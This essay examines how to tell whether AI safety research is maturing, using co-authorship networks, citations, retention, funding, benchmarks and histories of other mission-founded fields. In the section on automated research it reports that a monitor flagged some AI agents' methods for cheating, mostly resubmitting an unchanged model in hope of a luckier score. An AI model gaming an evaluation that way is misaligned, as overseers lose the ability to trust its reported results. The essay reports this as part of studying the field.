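Researchers can also study a field by looking at who works with whom. *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, 2009) followed eight fields from their beginnings, including superstring theory, quantum computing and carbon nanotubes. It linked two researchers if they had written a paper together. Young fields consisted of small, unconnected groups. In the successful fields, most of these groups later merged into a single network, in which a chain of co-authors joined almost any two people.

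A small example shows why the share of researchers in the largest connected group can help tell a maturing field from a larger one. Suppose a field has ten separate teams of ten people, and everyone has written a paper with everyone else on their team. Each team has 45 links, for a total of 450, and the largest connected group contains 10% of the field. Copying every team doubles the field to 200 people and 900 links, but the largest group's share falls to 5%, so growth alone makes the field look more fragmented. If instead nobody joins and nine new collaborations connect the original teams in a chain, the number of links rises by only 2%, to 459, but all 100 people now belong to one group.

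Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, describe how the number of links changes as a field grows:

links = E × authors^α

E is a constant for each field. If α is 1, links grow in proportion to authors and the average number of collaborators stays the same, as it would if every team were duplicated. If α is above 1, the average rises. The next table starts with a field of 100 authors and 150 links, an average of three collaborators each, and shows what happens when it grows to 1,600 authors.

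| α | Field with this exponent | Links | Collaborators per author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Cold fusion (approximately) | 2,400 | 3.0 |
| 1.05 | H5N1 influenza | 2,757 | 3.4 |
| 1.22 | Quantum computing | 4,417 | 5.5 |
| 1.38 | Cosmic inflation | 6,883 | 8.6 |

Research on cold fusion, the discredited claim that nuclear fusion can happen at about room temperature, apparently never formed a single network, despite hundreds of publications. This is suggestive, but it compares one failed field with a handful of successful ones. The exponent for H5N1 influenza, a sound subject, is barely higher than cold fusion's.

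A high exponent does not show that a field is right. String theory has an exponent of 1.36, although physicists have long criticised the theory for lacking experimental confirmation. Researchers can collaborate closely on a mistaken idea, and in AI safety they have reasons to collaborate besides good results, such as shared funders and fellowships. Silva and Oduro describe the safety community as dynamic but insular, with its own terminology and preferred sources.

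Large teams can also raise the exponent. A paper with five authors creates up to ten links, and one with 50 authors creates up to 1,225. A few position papers with long author lists could therefore make a field look much more collaborative than it is.

No one seems to have published either α or the share of authors in the largest group for AI safety or AI governance. The field is probably big enough for its groups to have merged. In seven of the nine fields that Bettencourt and Kaiser measured, the groups merged before the field had 1,000 authors, but in sustainability science they merged only after it had more than 6,000.

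The closest study is by Roytburg and Miller, who built a network of 4,564 authors with at least two conference papers on AI safety or AI ethics. They found that 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. Chains of up to five collaborations connected 16.9% of safety–ethics author pairs, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random, so the two communities were further apart than chance would predict. The gap was not huge, however, and half of the authors had used keywords from both sides.

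Roytburg and Miller also call the connections between the two communities fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure is still 53% when they shuffle the safety and ethics labels, which weakens this claim. Most of the concentration comes from a few very well-connected people in the network rather than from the divide between safety and ethics. Removing the top 100 authors reduces the figure to zero with either the real or the shuffled labels.

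None of this shows how united safety research is internally. Roytburg and Miller report that 80% of pairs of safety authors are within a fairly short distance of each other, but they define distance only for pairs connected by a chain. They also pool the data from 2020 to 2025, which hides any trend. Building a separate network for each year from the same data would give α and the size of the largest group.

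A smaller project, *What holds AI safety together?*, mapped co-authorship in 200 safety papers. A reader pointed out that it missed papers by several organisations that keep public lists of their work. Such omissions are a serious problem when mapping co-authorship, because leaving out one paper can split a network in two.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) accepts that Roytburg and Miller found fairly insular communities, but argues that such a network cannot show whether the communities' aims conflict. Some researchers want AI systems that behave with good social judgement, and others want to prevent AI from taking over. These groups could work separately for years and still have compatible goals, and people who work and publish together could have conflicting ones.

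### Citations into and out of the field

According to ETO, the average AI safety article from 2018 to 2023 had received 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. Hiring more people into the field would not by itself raise the safety average, even though they would cite each other, because every citation one safety article receives from another is also a reference the other gives. If the average safety article cites ten other safety articles, it also receives ten citations from inside the field, however large the field is.

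In that case, roughly 18 of the 28 citations would come from outside. If someone copied every safety researcher and outside interest stayed the same, the inside average would remain at ten and the outside average would fall to nine. A high average is therefore fairly good evidence that other researchers use the work. (The sum is approximate, because safety articles published after 2023 also cite the earlier ones.)

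ETO does not report how many of the citations come from inside the field, so the figure of ten is only an illustration. Its broad definition of safety also includes explainability, which people in medicine and engineering may cite without any interest in misaligned AI. In ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024, articles with American authors average 48 citations, those with Chinese authors 36 and those with German authors 32. As China's share of safety articles grows, the world average could fall even if each country's average stayed the same.

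A field's citations of outside work show how much it learns from its neighbours. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) examines this for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training from human feedback. Researchers in a separate field, evaluation metrics, have also spent years working out how to score AI output. Yet papers on reward models mostly cite each other and work from machine-learning conferences, while papers on evaluation metrics cite work from a wider range of venues.

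This pattern was stable from year to year, so researchers in this part of alignment did not cite the neighbouring field more often as their own grew. The method is crude. It assigns a cited paper to a field if its title or abstract contains a word such as "reward" or "metric", so it would miss borrowing from papers that use other words. Still, it would be easy to repeat for interpretability or dangerous-capability tests, and no one seems to have done so. There is no equivalent for governance, where the obvious thing to measure is how often researchers cite work on regulating medicines, aviation or nuclear power.

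Citations can also show how closely a field's research is connected. Toner and Acharya found technical safety research spread across eight groups of papers linked by citations: three on robustness, two on interpretability and three on reward learning. They judged 96% of papers in the largest robustness group relevant to the group's subject, compared with 68% in the largest reward learning group. These judgements were rough, and their report gives both 81% and 56% for another reward learning group.

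There was also a ninth group, of 1,268 papers about the risks and future of AI, but only 41% of them were relevant to safety. Its most cited works included popular books by Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom, along with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that tried to turn philosophical worries into technical problems. This suggests that people who wrote about AI risk in general and people who worked on robustness mostly cited different work, and that "AI safety" in 2022 was a name for several literatures.

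If those groups have since merged, that would be one of the clearest available signs that the field has matured. An update to the underlying map replaced the groups before Toner and Acharya published their report, so checking would require repeating their search and then applying the same method to papers from earlier years.

### The age of references

A field with lasting foundations should keep citing its older work, so the average age of its references might seem a good indicator. Unfortunately, it depends heavily on growth. If the number of papers grows at a constant annual rate g, and authors choose earlier papers at random, the average reference is this old:

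average age in years = (1 + g) / g

If a field grows 10% a year, its papers are 11 years old on average. At ETO's rate of 33% for safety articles, the average age is four years, and in a field that doubles every year it is two. Researchers in a fast-growing field will therefore cite recent work even if they value old work as much as anyone else does. The useful comparison is between the actual average age of the work they cite and the age that growth alone predicts.

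*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) measures insularity and the age of references for AI research in general. Papers funded by the largest technology companies are more insular than other AI papers and cite more recent work. A rise in company funding could therefore make the references in safety papers more recent without any change in how established the field is.

The evidence for AI safety itself is only suggestive. The three most cited works in Toner and Acharya's reward learning groups dated from 2000, 2004 and 2009, while the top two in robustness were from 2014 and 2015. Reward learning had older foundations mostly because it grew out of robotics. Even a proper measurement of the age of cited works would be hard to interpret, since researchers may cite old papers because they are still right or because nobody has improved on them.

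### Whether authors stay

Of the 20,690 authors in Roytburg and Miller's data, only 4,564 (22%) had written more than one paper on safety or ethics. The rest had not necessarily left the field.

Suppose 100 authors enter a field in its first year and the number of entrants doubles every year after that. By the end of the sixth year, 6,300 people have entered, 3,200 of them in that year alone. If everyone publishes once a year and nobody leaves, 49% of authors have at least two papers. If 100 people enter each year instead, the figure is 83%. The faster-growing field therefore appears to lose far more people, even though nobody leaves either one.

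Among authors whom Roytburg and Miller classed as purely safety, the share with at least two papers is lower still, at 13%. This is partly an effect of the classification. A single ethics keyword moves an author into the "mixed" category, and authors with more papers have more chances to use one. In the mixed category, 61% have at least two papers.

A fair measure would follow people who entered the field at the same time. It could count how many of those whose first safety paper appeared in 2021 published another in the next two years, then do the same for those who started in 2023. People who publish other AI research would be a useful comparison, because many students leave research after their degrees. No one seems to have published such figures for safety or governance. Conference data would also count some people as having left when they had only moved to a company or government institute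 and stopped submitting papers.

The fellowship surveys discussed earlier suggest that about 80% of former fellows stay in the field, but the programmes had selected those fellows for their commitment. A recent study of automated research gives limited evidence of how long researchers have worked in the field. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) recruited 28 people to represent experienced safety researchers, each with at least one year of technical safety work and a paper on a relevant subject. They averaged 2.5 years of experience, which is less time than a doctorate takes in many sciences. This shows how little time someone needs to count as experienced in this field, although the sample is not representative and rapid hiring lowers average experience anyway.

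### Independence from founders

If the organisations that started a field still do most of the work, the field may depend on their survival and on their view of which problems matter. The share of papers with no link to them helps distinguish a maturing field from a larger one, because duplicating every researcher would enlarge the field without changing that share. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports that the share of conference safety papers linked to a listed organisation or funder fell to 16% in 2026, which looks like growing independence.

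Some of the outside authors may have relabelled work they were already doing. Others may be less independent than they look. *What holds AI safety together?* notes that fellowships borrow mentors from universities and companies, and that fellows may list their graduate programme as their affiliation, so a paper from a safety fellowship can look like ordinary university research. Checking acknowledgements catches some of these cases, but only if the authors thank the fellowship.

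What happened to the two founding organisations is better evidence. By the end of 2024, the Future of Humanity Institute had closed and MIRI had turned to advocacy, yet McAleese counted more than twice as many technical researchers in 2025 as in 2022. Technical safety research no longer depends on these two organisations, which did nearly all of it in 2014.

The field still depends on one donor, Coefficient Giving, for more than half of its philanthropic funding. It survived the collapse of FTX, another large donor, in 2022, but Coefficient was still giving then, so the episode is no evidence of what would happen without Coefficient. One could estimate that by listing every safety and governance organisation and calculating how many would lose most of their income, but no one seems to have published such a list.

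Governments are a partial alternative to foundations as funders of governance research, since they pay for their own testing institutes and regulators. Government funding makes the field less dependent on one foundation but not necessarily more secure, because a government's priorities can also change after an election.

### Results that others can use

The most direct sign that a field is maturing is that researchers can use what others have already found, but this is also the hardest sign to measure. Independence and good connections would be of little use if each research group started from scratch.

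Shared benchmarks, standard tests that let researchers compare results, are one part of a maturing field. Chen and colleagues studied ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, they assembled three to five benchmarks to improve on and another to check the result. Some of these are recent, such as HarmBench (2024) for harmful requests and MASK (2025) for deception.

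The number of benchmarks does not distinguish a maturing field from a larger one, because more researchers will produce more benchmarks. A better indicator would be how many separate groups report results on the same benchmark, but there does not seem to be a count. A popular benchmark can also be a poor measure of the underlying problem. When Chen and colleagues optimised a model on only one benchmark for a failure, the improvement did not carry over to other benchmarks.

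Their study also measured, unusually directly, whether earlier work is useful. They had AI agents search for ways to reduce sycophancy, with and without a survey of the existing literature. The agents closed 29.4% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score with the survey, and 20.7% without it. They ran each condition only once, so the exact difference means little, but repeating the experiment with literature surveys from different years would show whether the field's knowledge was becoming more useful.

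The agents' methods show that this knowledge came from earlier research. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods built on a 2023 approach that trains a model on artificial examples. For jailbreaks, the agents combined ordinary safety training with a technique based on a finding from interpretability. The technique, which other researchers described in 2024, edits the direction inside a model associated with refusing requests.

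Replication, in which other researchers repeat an experiment, perhaps on a different model, and report whether they get the same result, is a more traditional sign of cumulative research. No one seems to have counted replications in AI safety. A useful measure would include failed replications and divide the total by the number of original findings, since a larger field will have more replications and more findings.

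A mature field should also be able to test a research agenda and give it up. The number of safety papers about agent foundations barely changed, but their share fell sharply because the total grew. The drop therefore doesn't show that researchers tested the approach and rejected it.

A proper audit of whether the field has matured would start with the research agendas of a fixed date, such as those covered in the 2018 "AGI Safety Literature Review" by Everitt, Lea and Hutter. For each agenda, it would record whether researchers had tested the main ideas, what they found, and whether people stopped working on it because of those findings or because funding and fashion had changed. No one appears to have done such an audit. Existing surveys mostly record what people work on, and researchers can change topics without having learned anything.

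### Adoption by companies and governments

Companies train almost all commercial chatbots with human feedback, a method that came out of alignment research. The method also makes chatbots more pleasant and useful, so companies' adoption of a safety measure that costs them money or delays a release would be stronger evidence that the field is maturing. Success can even make safety research look smaller, because the people improving a method may stop calling their work safety once it becomes ordinary engineering.

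For governance, the nearest equivalent is the policies in which the leading AI companies state which capabilities would make them add safeguards. Silva and Oduro write that these policies differ in name and structure but converge on the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. The exceptions are Nvidia and Cohere, which also cover discrimination. In 2018 GovAI described its field as in its infancy, so this convergence among competing companies is a considerable change.

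It is less clear that research caused the agreement, or that the agreed thresholds work. Companies wrote their policies internally and could have copied each other. Silva and Oduro also argue that influence runs in the opposite direction, because company policies determine which tests people build, and those tests affect which research gets funded and published. If they are right, safety research and company policy could become more alike while both leave out the same problems.

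Laws are easier to check, since legislatures publish their drafts and the evidence they received. One could trace proposals from research papers into the EU's AI Act or other rules and count how many survived. This would take much more work than counting papers that mention the Act, as the existing literature searches do.

### Journals, posts and degrees

Established fields usually have their own journals or conferences, permanent academic posts and degrees. Doubling the number of researchers would not by itself create any of these, although a larger field can support them more easily.

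AI ethics is ahead of AI safety in having its own conferences. Roytburg and Miller's data include 890 papers from the main conference on fairness and accountability and 583 from another on AI, ethics and society. The only such conference on the safety side, for secure and trustworthy machine learning, is much newer and contributed 130. Roytburg and Miller hoped that the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI would bring the two communities together, but noticed that its call for papers still put the two subjects in separate tracks.

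Safety researchers may not need their own conferences, because the people who build AI models are more likely to see work published at general machine-learning conferences. A field that sets up its own conferences can lose that audience. For example, Silva and Oduro found 254 papers focused on race, and 55% of them had appeared at three ethics conferences that accounted for only 2.5% of all the papers in the study.

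Governance papers have the opposite problem, since they are scattered across many journals. No one seems to have counted professorships, doctoral theses or degree programmes over time in either field, though job advertisements and thesis databases would make this possible. A count should separate permanent posts from grant-funded ones, because a university that funds a professorship itself has made a longer commitment than one that accepts a donor's money for three years.

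Another indicator is how long a newcomer needs to get up to speed, which Dafoe put at several months for governance in 2018. A short survey of supervisors every few years could track this. An increase would suggest that there was more to learn, since the time needed would not change merely because more newcomers arrived. However, better teaching could shorten it even as knowledge accumulated.

### When growth slows a field down

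A field's size may also hinder its maturation. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. It found that new ideas gain attention less easily in subjects with many papers.

They suggest two reasons. Reviewers and readers with too much to read judge a new paper by its relation to famous ones, so authors have an incentive to stay close to those. And when many new ideas arrive at once, they compete for attention and none spreads through the whole field.

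To see whether a paper changes direction or continues existing work, they looked at the papers that cite it later. If these mostly ignore the earlier work on which it was based, it counts as disruptive. If they mostly cite the earlier work too, it does not. Their fitted estimates fall steeply with the size of the subject:

| Papers per year | Share of papers that are disruptive | Share in the most disruptive 5% |
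|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

As a field grows, its most cited papers also become harder to displace. Chu and Evans compared the ranking of a subject's 50 most cited papers in one year with the ranking in the next. The correlation, which would be 1 if nothing changed, was 0.25 when a subject published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 when it published 100,000. A stable list of most cited papers could therefore mean that a field has agreed on its foundational work, or only that it has become too large for new papers to get noticed.

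In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans discuss the more favourable reading, that a young field may explore several directions, settle on a fruitful one, and grow because of it. They found that field size still had an effect after they allowed for the passage of time, but could not rule out other explanations.

How much this should worry safety researchers depends on how broadly the field is defined. The three main machine-learning conferences accepted 744 safety papers in 2025, few enough for new ideas to spread. ETO's broad count implies roughly 14,000 articles in 2023 if growth was steady, which is beyond the middle row of the table. A safety researcher who also tries to keep up with AI as a whole faces well over 100,000 articles a year. No one seems to have calculated these measures for safety research, and it is too early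 to do so for recent papers because their later citations do not exist yet.

### Research done by AI

AI systems now do some of the research, which weakens the connection between the number of researchers and the amount of research. None of the comparisons so far accounts for this.

Chen and colleagues set up teams of five agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each team one of the ten alignment failures. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it, and spent about 30 minutes training a small model. A separate program then scored the model. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours and produced 1,601 methods across all runs. For every failure, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

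The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose an idea for one of seven failures. In all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents with a human idea did not improve their results. The comparison favours the agents because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and because the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. A few people with a team of agents can still try far more methods than they could by hand.

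This project would add only three people to a head count and one paper to a paper count. But ICLR and ICML accepted 999 safety papers in 2026, and the project's agents wrote more short papers than that. Most of the agents' papers describe small variations and would never pass peer review, but the comparison shows that counts of authors and papers can now differ greatly from the amount of research done.

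AI agents could also distort the better indicators. If a researcher works with agents instead of two students, the co-authorship network loses links and the field looks more fragmented. If agents help each person write more papers, Lotka's exponent falls even though nobody has become more committed to the field. Agents should distort retention and independence from funders less, because these indicators describe people and institutions.

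Chen and colleagues' agents mostly converged on whatever method dominated the literature on each failure, which may be connected to Chu and Evans's concern about new ideas. When an experiment accepted only novel methods, the winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. In separate behavioural tests, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Agents can evidently be original when required to, but by default they may strengthen a field's existing habits.

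The results cover only failures that a benchmark or an automated test can measure. In work on supervising systems that people struggle to check, an agent's mistakes could go unnoticed. A monitor also flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, most of them attempts to resubmit an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. If agents speed up benchmark work more than other work, safety research will shift towards topics that are easy to score, even if no researcher changes subject.

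Estimating the number of researchers from budgets will also become less reliable. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for their human researchers, although the $4 excludes the computing needed to train the models. An agent running all year would cost about $35,000, roughly a tenth of the cost of employing a safety researcher. An organisation could keep the same staff, spend more on agents and do several times as much research. For head counts from 2026 onwards to be comparable with earlier ones, organisations would also need to report how many hours their agents worked and how much they spent on computing.

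## Other fields founded by a mission

Growth of about 30% a year in researchers or papers is hard to judge without comparing it with other fields. The most useful comparisons are mission-founded fields, which people set up more to achieve a practical or moral goal than to explain something. Conservation biology, bioethics and sustainability science grew into established fields, while cryonics and molecular nanotechnology did not.

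### What makes a comparison fair

Percentage growth usually slows as a field gets bigger, so comparing a new field with an older field's later years tends to make the new one's growth look remarkable. A fair comparison matches fields by years since founding. For example, Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, cites counts of full-time environmental lobbyists in the United States that rose from two in 1969 to 40 in 1975 and 88 in 1985. That is growth of 65% a year for the first six years and 8% a year for the next ten.

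AI safety has no agreed founding date. MIRI dates from 2000, but the field only began to attract many machine-learning researchers around 2016. The years from 2018 to 2025 are therefore years 18 to 25 of the field if counted from MIRI's founding, or years 2 to 9 if counted from 2016.

Comparing growth between fields also requires counts that set each field's boundaries in similar ways. A keyword search for conservation articles resembles ETO's broad count of AI safety articles, but has little in common with McAleese's list of employers or a count of papers at three conferences.

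A fair comparison also includes fields that failed. These are hard to find because historians rarely write about fields that faded after a few years. If we look only at fields that people still remember, we will conclude that new fields usually succeed.

### Conservation biology

Conservation biology emerged in the mid-1980s to protect the Earth's biological diversity, as Meine, Soulé and Noss (2006) recount in *A mission-driven discipline*. Michael Soulé, the biologist who did most to found it, called it a "crisis" science and compared it to cancer biology, which also rests on scientific and moral principles. A scholarly society and a journal, *Conservation Biology*, soon followed. The society now has thousands of members, and at least 24 journals are largely about the subject, but AI safety has no comparable society or set of journals.

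The number of conservation articles rose from fewer than 150 in 1990 to more than 4,000 in 2012, according to *Is conservation research money being spent wisely?* (Stroud et al., 2014). That is about 16% a year, or a doubling every 4.6 years. The series starts about five years after the field's founding, so it leaves out the period when percentage growth was probably fastest. However, it may overstate growth after 1990, because literature databases hold fewer abstracts from 1990 than from 2012, so a keyword search would find a smaller share of the early articles.

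Stroud and colleagues doubted that this growth had followed the needs of conservation and thought researchers might instead have followed changes in funding. In *Changing trends and persisting biases in three decades of conservation science* (2017), Di Marco, Chapman and colleagues tested how well research matched need by reading and classifying 2,553 articles published from 2011 to 2015 in three leading journals.

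The research poorly matched the distribution of species and the threats to them. Three-quarters of the articles dealt with vertebrates and only 18% with invertebrates. Among vertebrates, mammals and birds received far more attention than their numbers of species or threatened species would justify. Fish make up half of all vertebrate species but were the subject of 16% of vertebrate articles. About 40% of the studies took place in the United States, Australia or the United Kingdom, compared with 10% in Africa and 6% in South East Asia, a region where biodiversity is rich and highly threatened.

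Thirty years after its founding, conservation biology was slowly narrowing some of these gaps. The share of articles on invertebrates, genetic diversity or aquatic systems was 50% to 60% higher than before 2010, and the share on amphibians, the most threatened vertebrates, had doubled.

The same test is much harder to run on AI safety, because safety researchers disagree about which dangers are most serious, whereas conservationists can compare their articles with a list of threatened species. Still, the fact that few conference papers cover control and scheming could be a similar mismatch, at least for people who think those topics address the most serious dangers.

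### Growing away from the parent discipline

Conservation biologists originally meant to apply ecology to practical problems. In *Relationship between conservation biology and ecology shown through machine reading*, Hintzen, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2020) examined whether they still do. They ran a program over the full text of 32,104 articles published from 2000 to 2014 in 16 journals from the two fields. The program grouped words that tend to appear together into 50 topics and estimated how much of each article belonged to each topic. The researchers counted an article as being about a topic if more than 5% of it belonged to that topic.

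Ecology changed little over the period, but conservation biology moved towards policy and human behaviour. The number of conservation articles with typically ecological content rose until 2005 and then fell. By 2014 it was about the same as a decade earlier, even though the field had grown. If these articles had kept their earlier share, the conservation journals would have published about 1,200 more of them.

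Hintzen and colleagues suspect that ecological theory proved less useful than its supporters had promised. For example, conservationists used the relationship between a habitat's area and its number of species to predict extinctions, but the predictions were poor. Another possibility is that the journals became more specialised and researchers sent their ecological work elsewhere. Checking this would require following individual authors, which the study did not do.

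The study also shows that a sign of maturity can be hard to interpret, because a field can lose something useful as it becomes independent of its parent discipline. Of the citations in conservation articles to other articles in the collection, 87% were to conservation articles and 13% to ecology articles. Hintzen and colleagues take this as evidence that conservation biology is a mature field with its own concerns, but they also call the decline of general ecological ideas in it "real and worrying".

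AI safety has so far moved closer to its parent discipline, machine learning, since safety papers make up a rising share of that field's main conferences. But it also shows faint signs of the shift that conservation biology went through. Agent foundations, the most theoretical part of the field, has lost share, and governance has been hiring at least as fast as technical research. If the parallel holds, a growing share of the work will concern companies, governments and the public, and a count based on machine-learning conferences will miss more and more of it.

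### Bioethics and the value of a vacuum

Bioethics is probably the best comparison for AI governance. It developed in the 1960s and 1970s around technologies that raised questions their inventors could not answer alone. When a Seattle hospital made long-term kidney dialysis possible, for instance, it had far more patients than machines. According to *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?* (Aulisio, 2016), the hospital appointed a mostly lay committee, which considered candidates' income, marital status and occupation. Press coverage of the committee caused an uproar.

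Muehlhauser's account of what happened next relies heavily on the historian Robert Baker. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association left ethical judgements to each doctor's conscience. Courts and officials who wanted guidance therefore turned to philosophers, theologians and lawyers, who had begun to call themselves bioethicists. In Britain and the Netherlands, medical societies kept their authority over such questions, and bioethicists had much less influence.

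If Baker is right, bioethics grew quickly in the United States because the medical profession had left the subject alone. AI companies, by contrast, employ their own safety staff and write their own safety policies, so governance researchers have to compete with them for influence. But governments have started to hire people who can check the companies' claims, which creates a demand similar to the one early bioethicists met.

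Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent only $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The Kennedy Foundation launched the Kennedy Institute at Georgetown University in 1971 with $1.35 million (roughly $8.5 million in 2019 prices), while Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to launch CSET at the same university in 2019. The Kennedy Institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. GovAI grew from five researchers to about ten in the four years after 2018. Some early bioethics institutions therefore grew at least as fast as their counterparts in AI governance.

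### How fast did bioethics reach medical schools?

Muehlhauser quotes Baker's striking figures for medical education. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required students to take a course in medical ethics. By 1984, according to Baker, 84% did. Other accounts of the same figure make the change much less dramatic. *Time for a unified approach to medical ethics* and *Bioethics Education* both date it to 1985 and describe it as the share of schools that taught "human values" in the first two years, which need not mean a required ethics course. The main surveys measured different things:

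| Year | What the survey counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Required medical ethics course | 0 of 94 schools |
| 1974 | Any required teaching of medical ethics | 6 of 107 (6%) |
| 1985 | "Human values" teaching in the first two years | 84% |
| 1989 | Separate required course | 43 of 127 (34%) |
| 2000 | Separate required course | 46 of 125 (37%) |
| About 2002 | Required formal ethics course | 69 of 87 (79%) |
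| 2022 | Mandatory introductory course | 54 of 61 (89%) |

The 1989 and 2000 figures use the same definition and show almost no growth in 11 years. The next figure is more than twice as high, but the Petrie-Flom Center's *Ethics Education in U.S. Medical Schools Curricula* (2022) dates it to only two years later, which is too little time for many schools to have added a course. The later survey probably also counted required courses that covered ethics along with other subjects, and schools with an ethics course may have been more likely to reply. Uneven response may also have skewed the last row, because only 39% of schools answered, according to *Ethics education in US allopathic medical schools*.

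Bioethics became a normal part of medical training, but it took closer to 30 years than 12, and the courses had little in common. The 58 course outlines collected for *Ethics education in US medical schools* listed 1,191 different readings, only eight of which appeared at more than six schools. Repeating this count for university courses on AI safety would be easy and would show whether teachers agree on what a newcomer should know.

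### Hospital committees, courts and accreditors

Another famous figure from the history of bioethics relies on percentages from two different surveys, which cannot be compared. According to this figure, the share of American hospitals with an ethics committee rose from 4.3% to 60% in about two years, after a presidential commission encouraged hospitals to set them up.

The 4.3% comes from *Hospital Ethics Committees*, the commission's own survey, by Youngner, Jackson and colleagues (1983). They found committees in 17 of 400 hospitals with more than 200 beds and in none of 202 smaller ones. After weighting the sample to match the country, they estimated that about 1% of all hospitals had a committee. They counted a committee only if it could take part in decisions about individual patients, and they rejected eight of the 25 hospitals that had reported one.

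The 60% comes from a 1985 survey. Heitman (1995), in *Institutional Ethics Committees*, reports that the same organisation had found committees in 26% of responding hospitals in 1983. The like-for-like rise was therefore 2.3-fold, from 26% to 60%, not fourteenfold. However, the number of non-teaching hospitals with a committee fell by almost 10% between the two surveys. A change in which hospitals replied could explain that fall, and could also have affected the total.

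A rise from 26% to 60% in two years is still very fast, but the commission probably caused only part of it. Aulisio writes that the commission endorsed ethics committees. According to Heitman, it wanted more study before anyone recommended them, although it printed a model law for setting them up. In the same two years, the federal government tried to regulate the treatment of severely impaired newborns, and hospital and medical associations promoted ethics committees as an alternative.

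New Jersey provides the clearest evidence that an outside shock can enlarge a field. In 1976 the state's supreme court ruled on the case of Karen Quinlan, an unconscious patient whose parents wanted doctors to remove her respirator, and said that such decisions should go to an ethics committee. Six years later, a survey by Youngner and colleagues found that 39% of the large New Jersey hospitals in its sample had a committee, versus about 2.6% (10 of roughly 382) in the rest of the country. Asked why they existed, 71% of the New Jersey committees cited the Quinlan ruling, compared with 10% elsewhere.

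Later rules had similar effects. A 1987 Maryland law required hospitals to have ethics committees, and two years later 55 of the 63 Maryland hospitals in one survey had them, compared with 29 of 114 in Virginia. However, 14 of 18 hospitals in the District of Columbia also had them, so committees could become common without such a law. From January 1992, the main hospital accreditor required hospitals to have some way of handling ethical issues, and by the end of the decade more than 90% of hospitals had a committee.

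Growth that follows from a rule does not always bring much activity. The committees in the 1982 survey reviewed an average of one case a year, though their chairs rated them as effective. Heitman expected that hospitals that set up a committee mainly to satisfy the accreditor would not have an active one for some time. Many of the compliance jobs the EU's AI Act creates could likewise involve little work.

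### Sustainability science

Sustainability science is the study of how people can meet their needs without using up the natural systems they depend on. Like AI safety, it began with a problem that no existing discipline covered. Oak Ridge National Laboratory described it as an attempt to create a science "out of thin air" because society needed one.

*After 25 years, sustainability is a growing science that's here to stay* (2011) reports on research by Luís Bettencourt and Jasleen Kaur. They found that about 37,000 authors in 174 countries had published on sustainability between 1974 and 2010. The number of authors doubled every 8.3 years, or grew 8.7% a year. That rate is about half the rate for conservation articles and less than a third of the rate for AI safety researchers, though the sustainability rate is an average over 36 years.

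For most of this time, the authors worked in separate groups. Bettencourt and Kaur (2011), in *Evolution and structure of sustainability science*, concluded that a new field had formed "only in recent years", when chains of co-authors came to link most of its researchers. Southern Fried Science's *The birth of sustainability science* puts the change in 2000, 26 years after the first publications in the data, which were counted as part of the field in retrospect.

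The size of a literature can be misleading evidence that a field exists. A count of authors in 1995 would have shown a large and growing literature, but most of those authors had no connection to one another. The broad definition of AI safety could obscure similar divisions, like those between Toner and Acharya's groups of papers.

Bettencourt concluded from the network that sustainability science had become a legitimate scientific practice, but he said nobody knew whether it would solve the problems it was meant to solve.

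### Two fields that stalled

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. It began in the 1960s, but by 2017 companies had preserved only about 250 people, and few scientists took it seriously. In the 1980s, Eric Drexler developed the idea of molecular nanotechnology, tiny machines that could build almost anything by bonding atoms together precisely. Its supporters promoted it steadily for three decades but attracted little funding or scientific interest.

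Muehlhauser noticed a similar history in both cases. The early supporters wrote for the general public before doing much technical work, and they got a lot of media coverage. They were also dismissive of scientists in the neighbouring fields of cryobiology (the study of living things at low temperatures) and chemistry, who were the people best placed to join them. Many of these scientists took offence, and some wrongly believed that the publicity had brought in large sums of money.

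Cryobiologists then worked to keep cryonicists out. According to one cryonicist, whose account may be one-sided, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds, changed their society's bylaws to exclude them, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

Muehlhauser says he is very unsure how much the hostility mattered. Both fields may depend on something impossible, which would be enough to explain why they stayed small. It would also explain the hostility, since scientists tend to resent publicity for ideas they think are wrong. Two cases with no comparison group are not enough to separate these explanations.

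Molecular nanotechnology also shows that a field's name can catch on even if its original programme fails. When the US government set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative, it largely excluded Drexler and funded chemistry and materials science instead. Most of what people now call nanotechnology is that work. A count of papers containing the word would show a boom even though the original programme had stalled. The same could happen to AI safety if the name spreads to ordinary work on reliable products while the research its founders wanted stays small.

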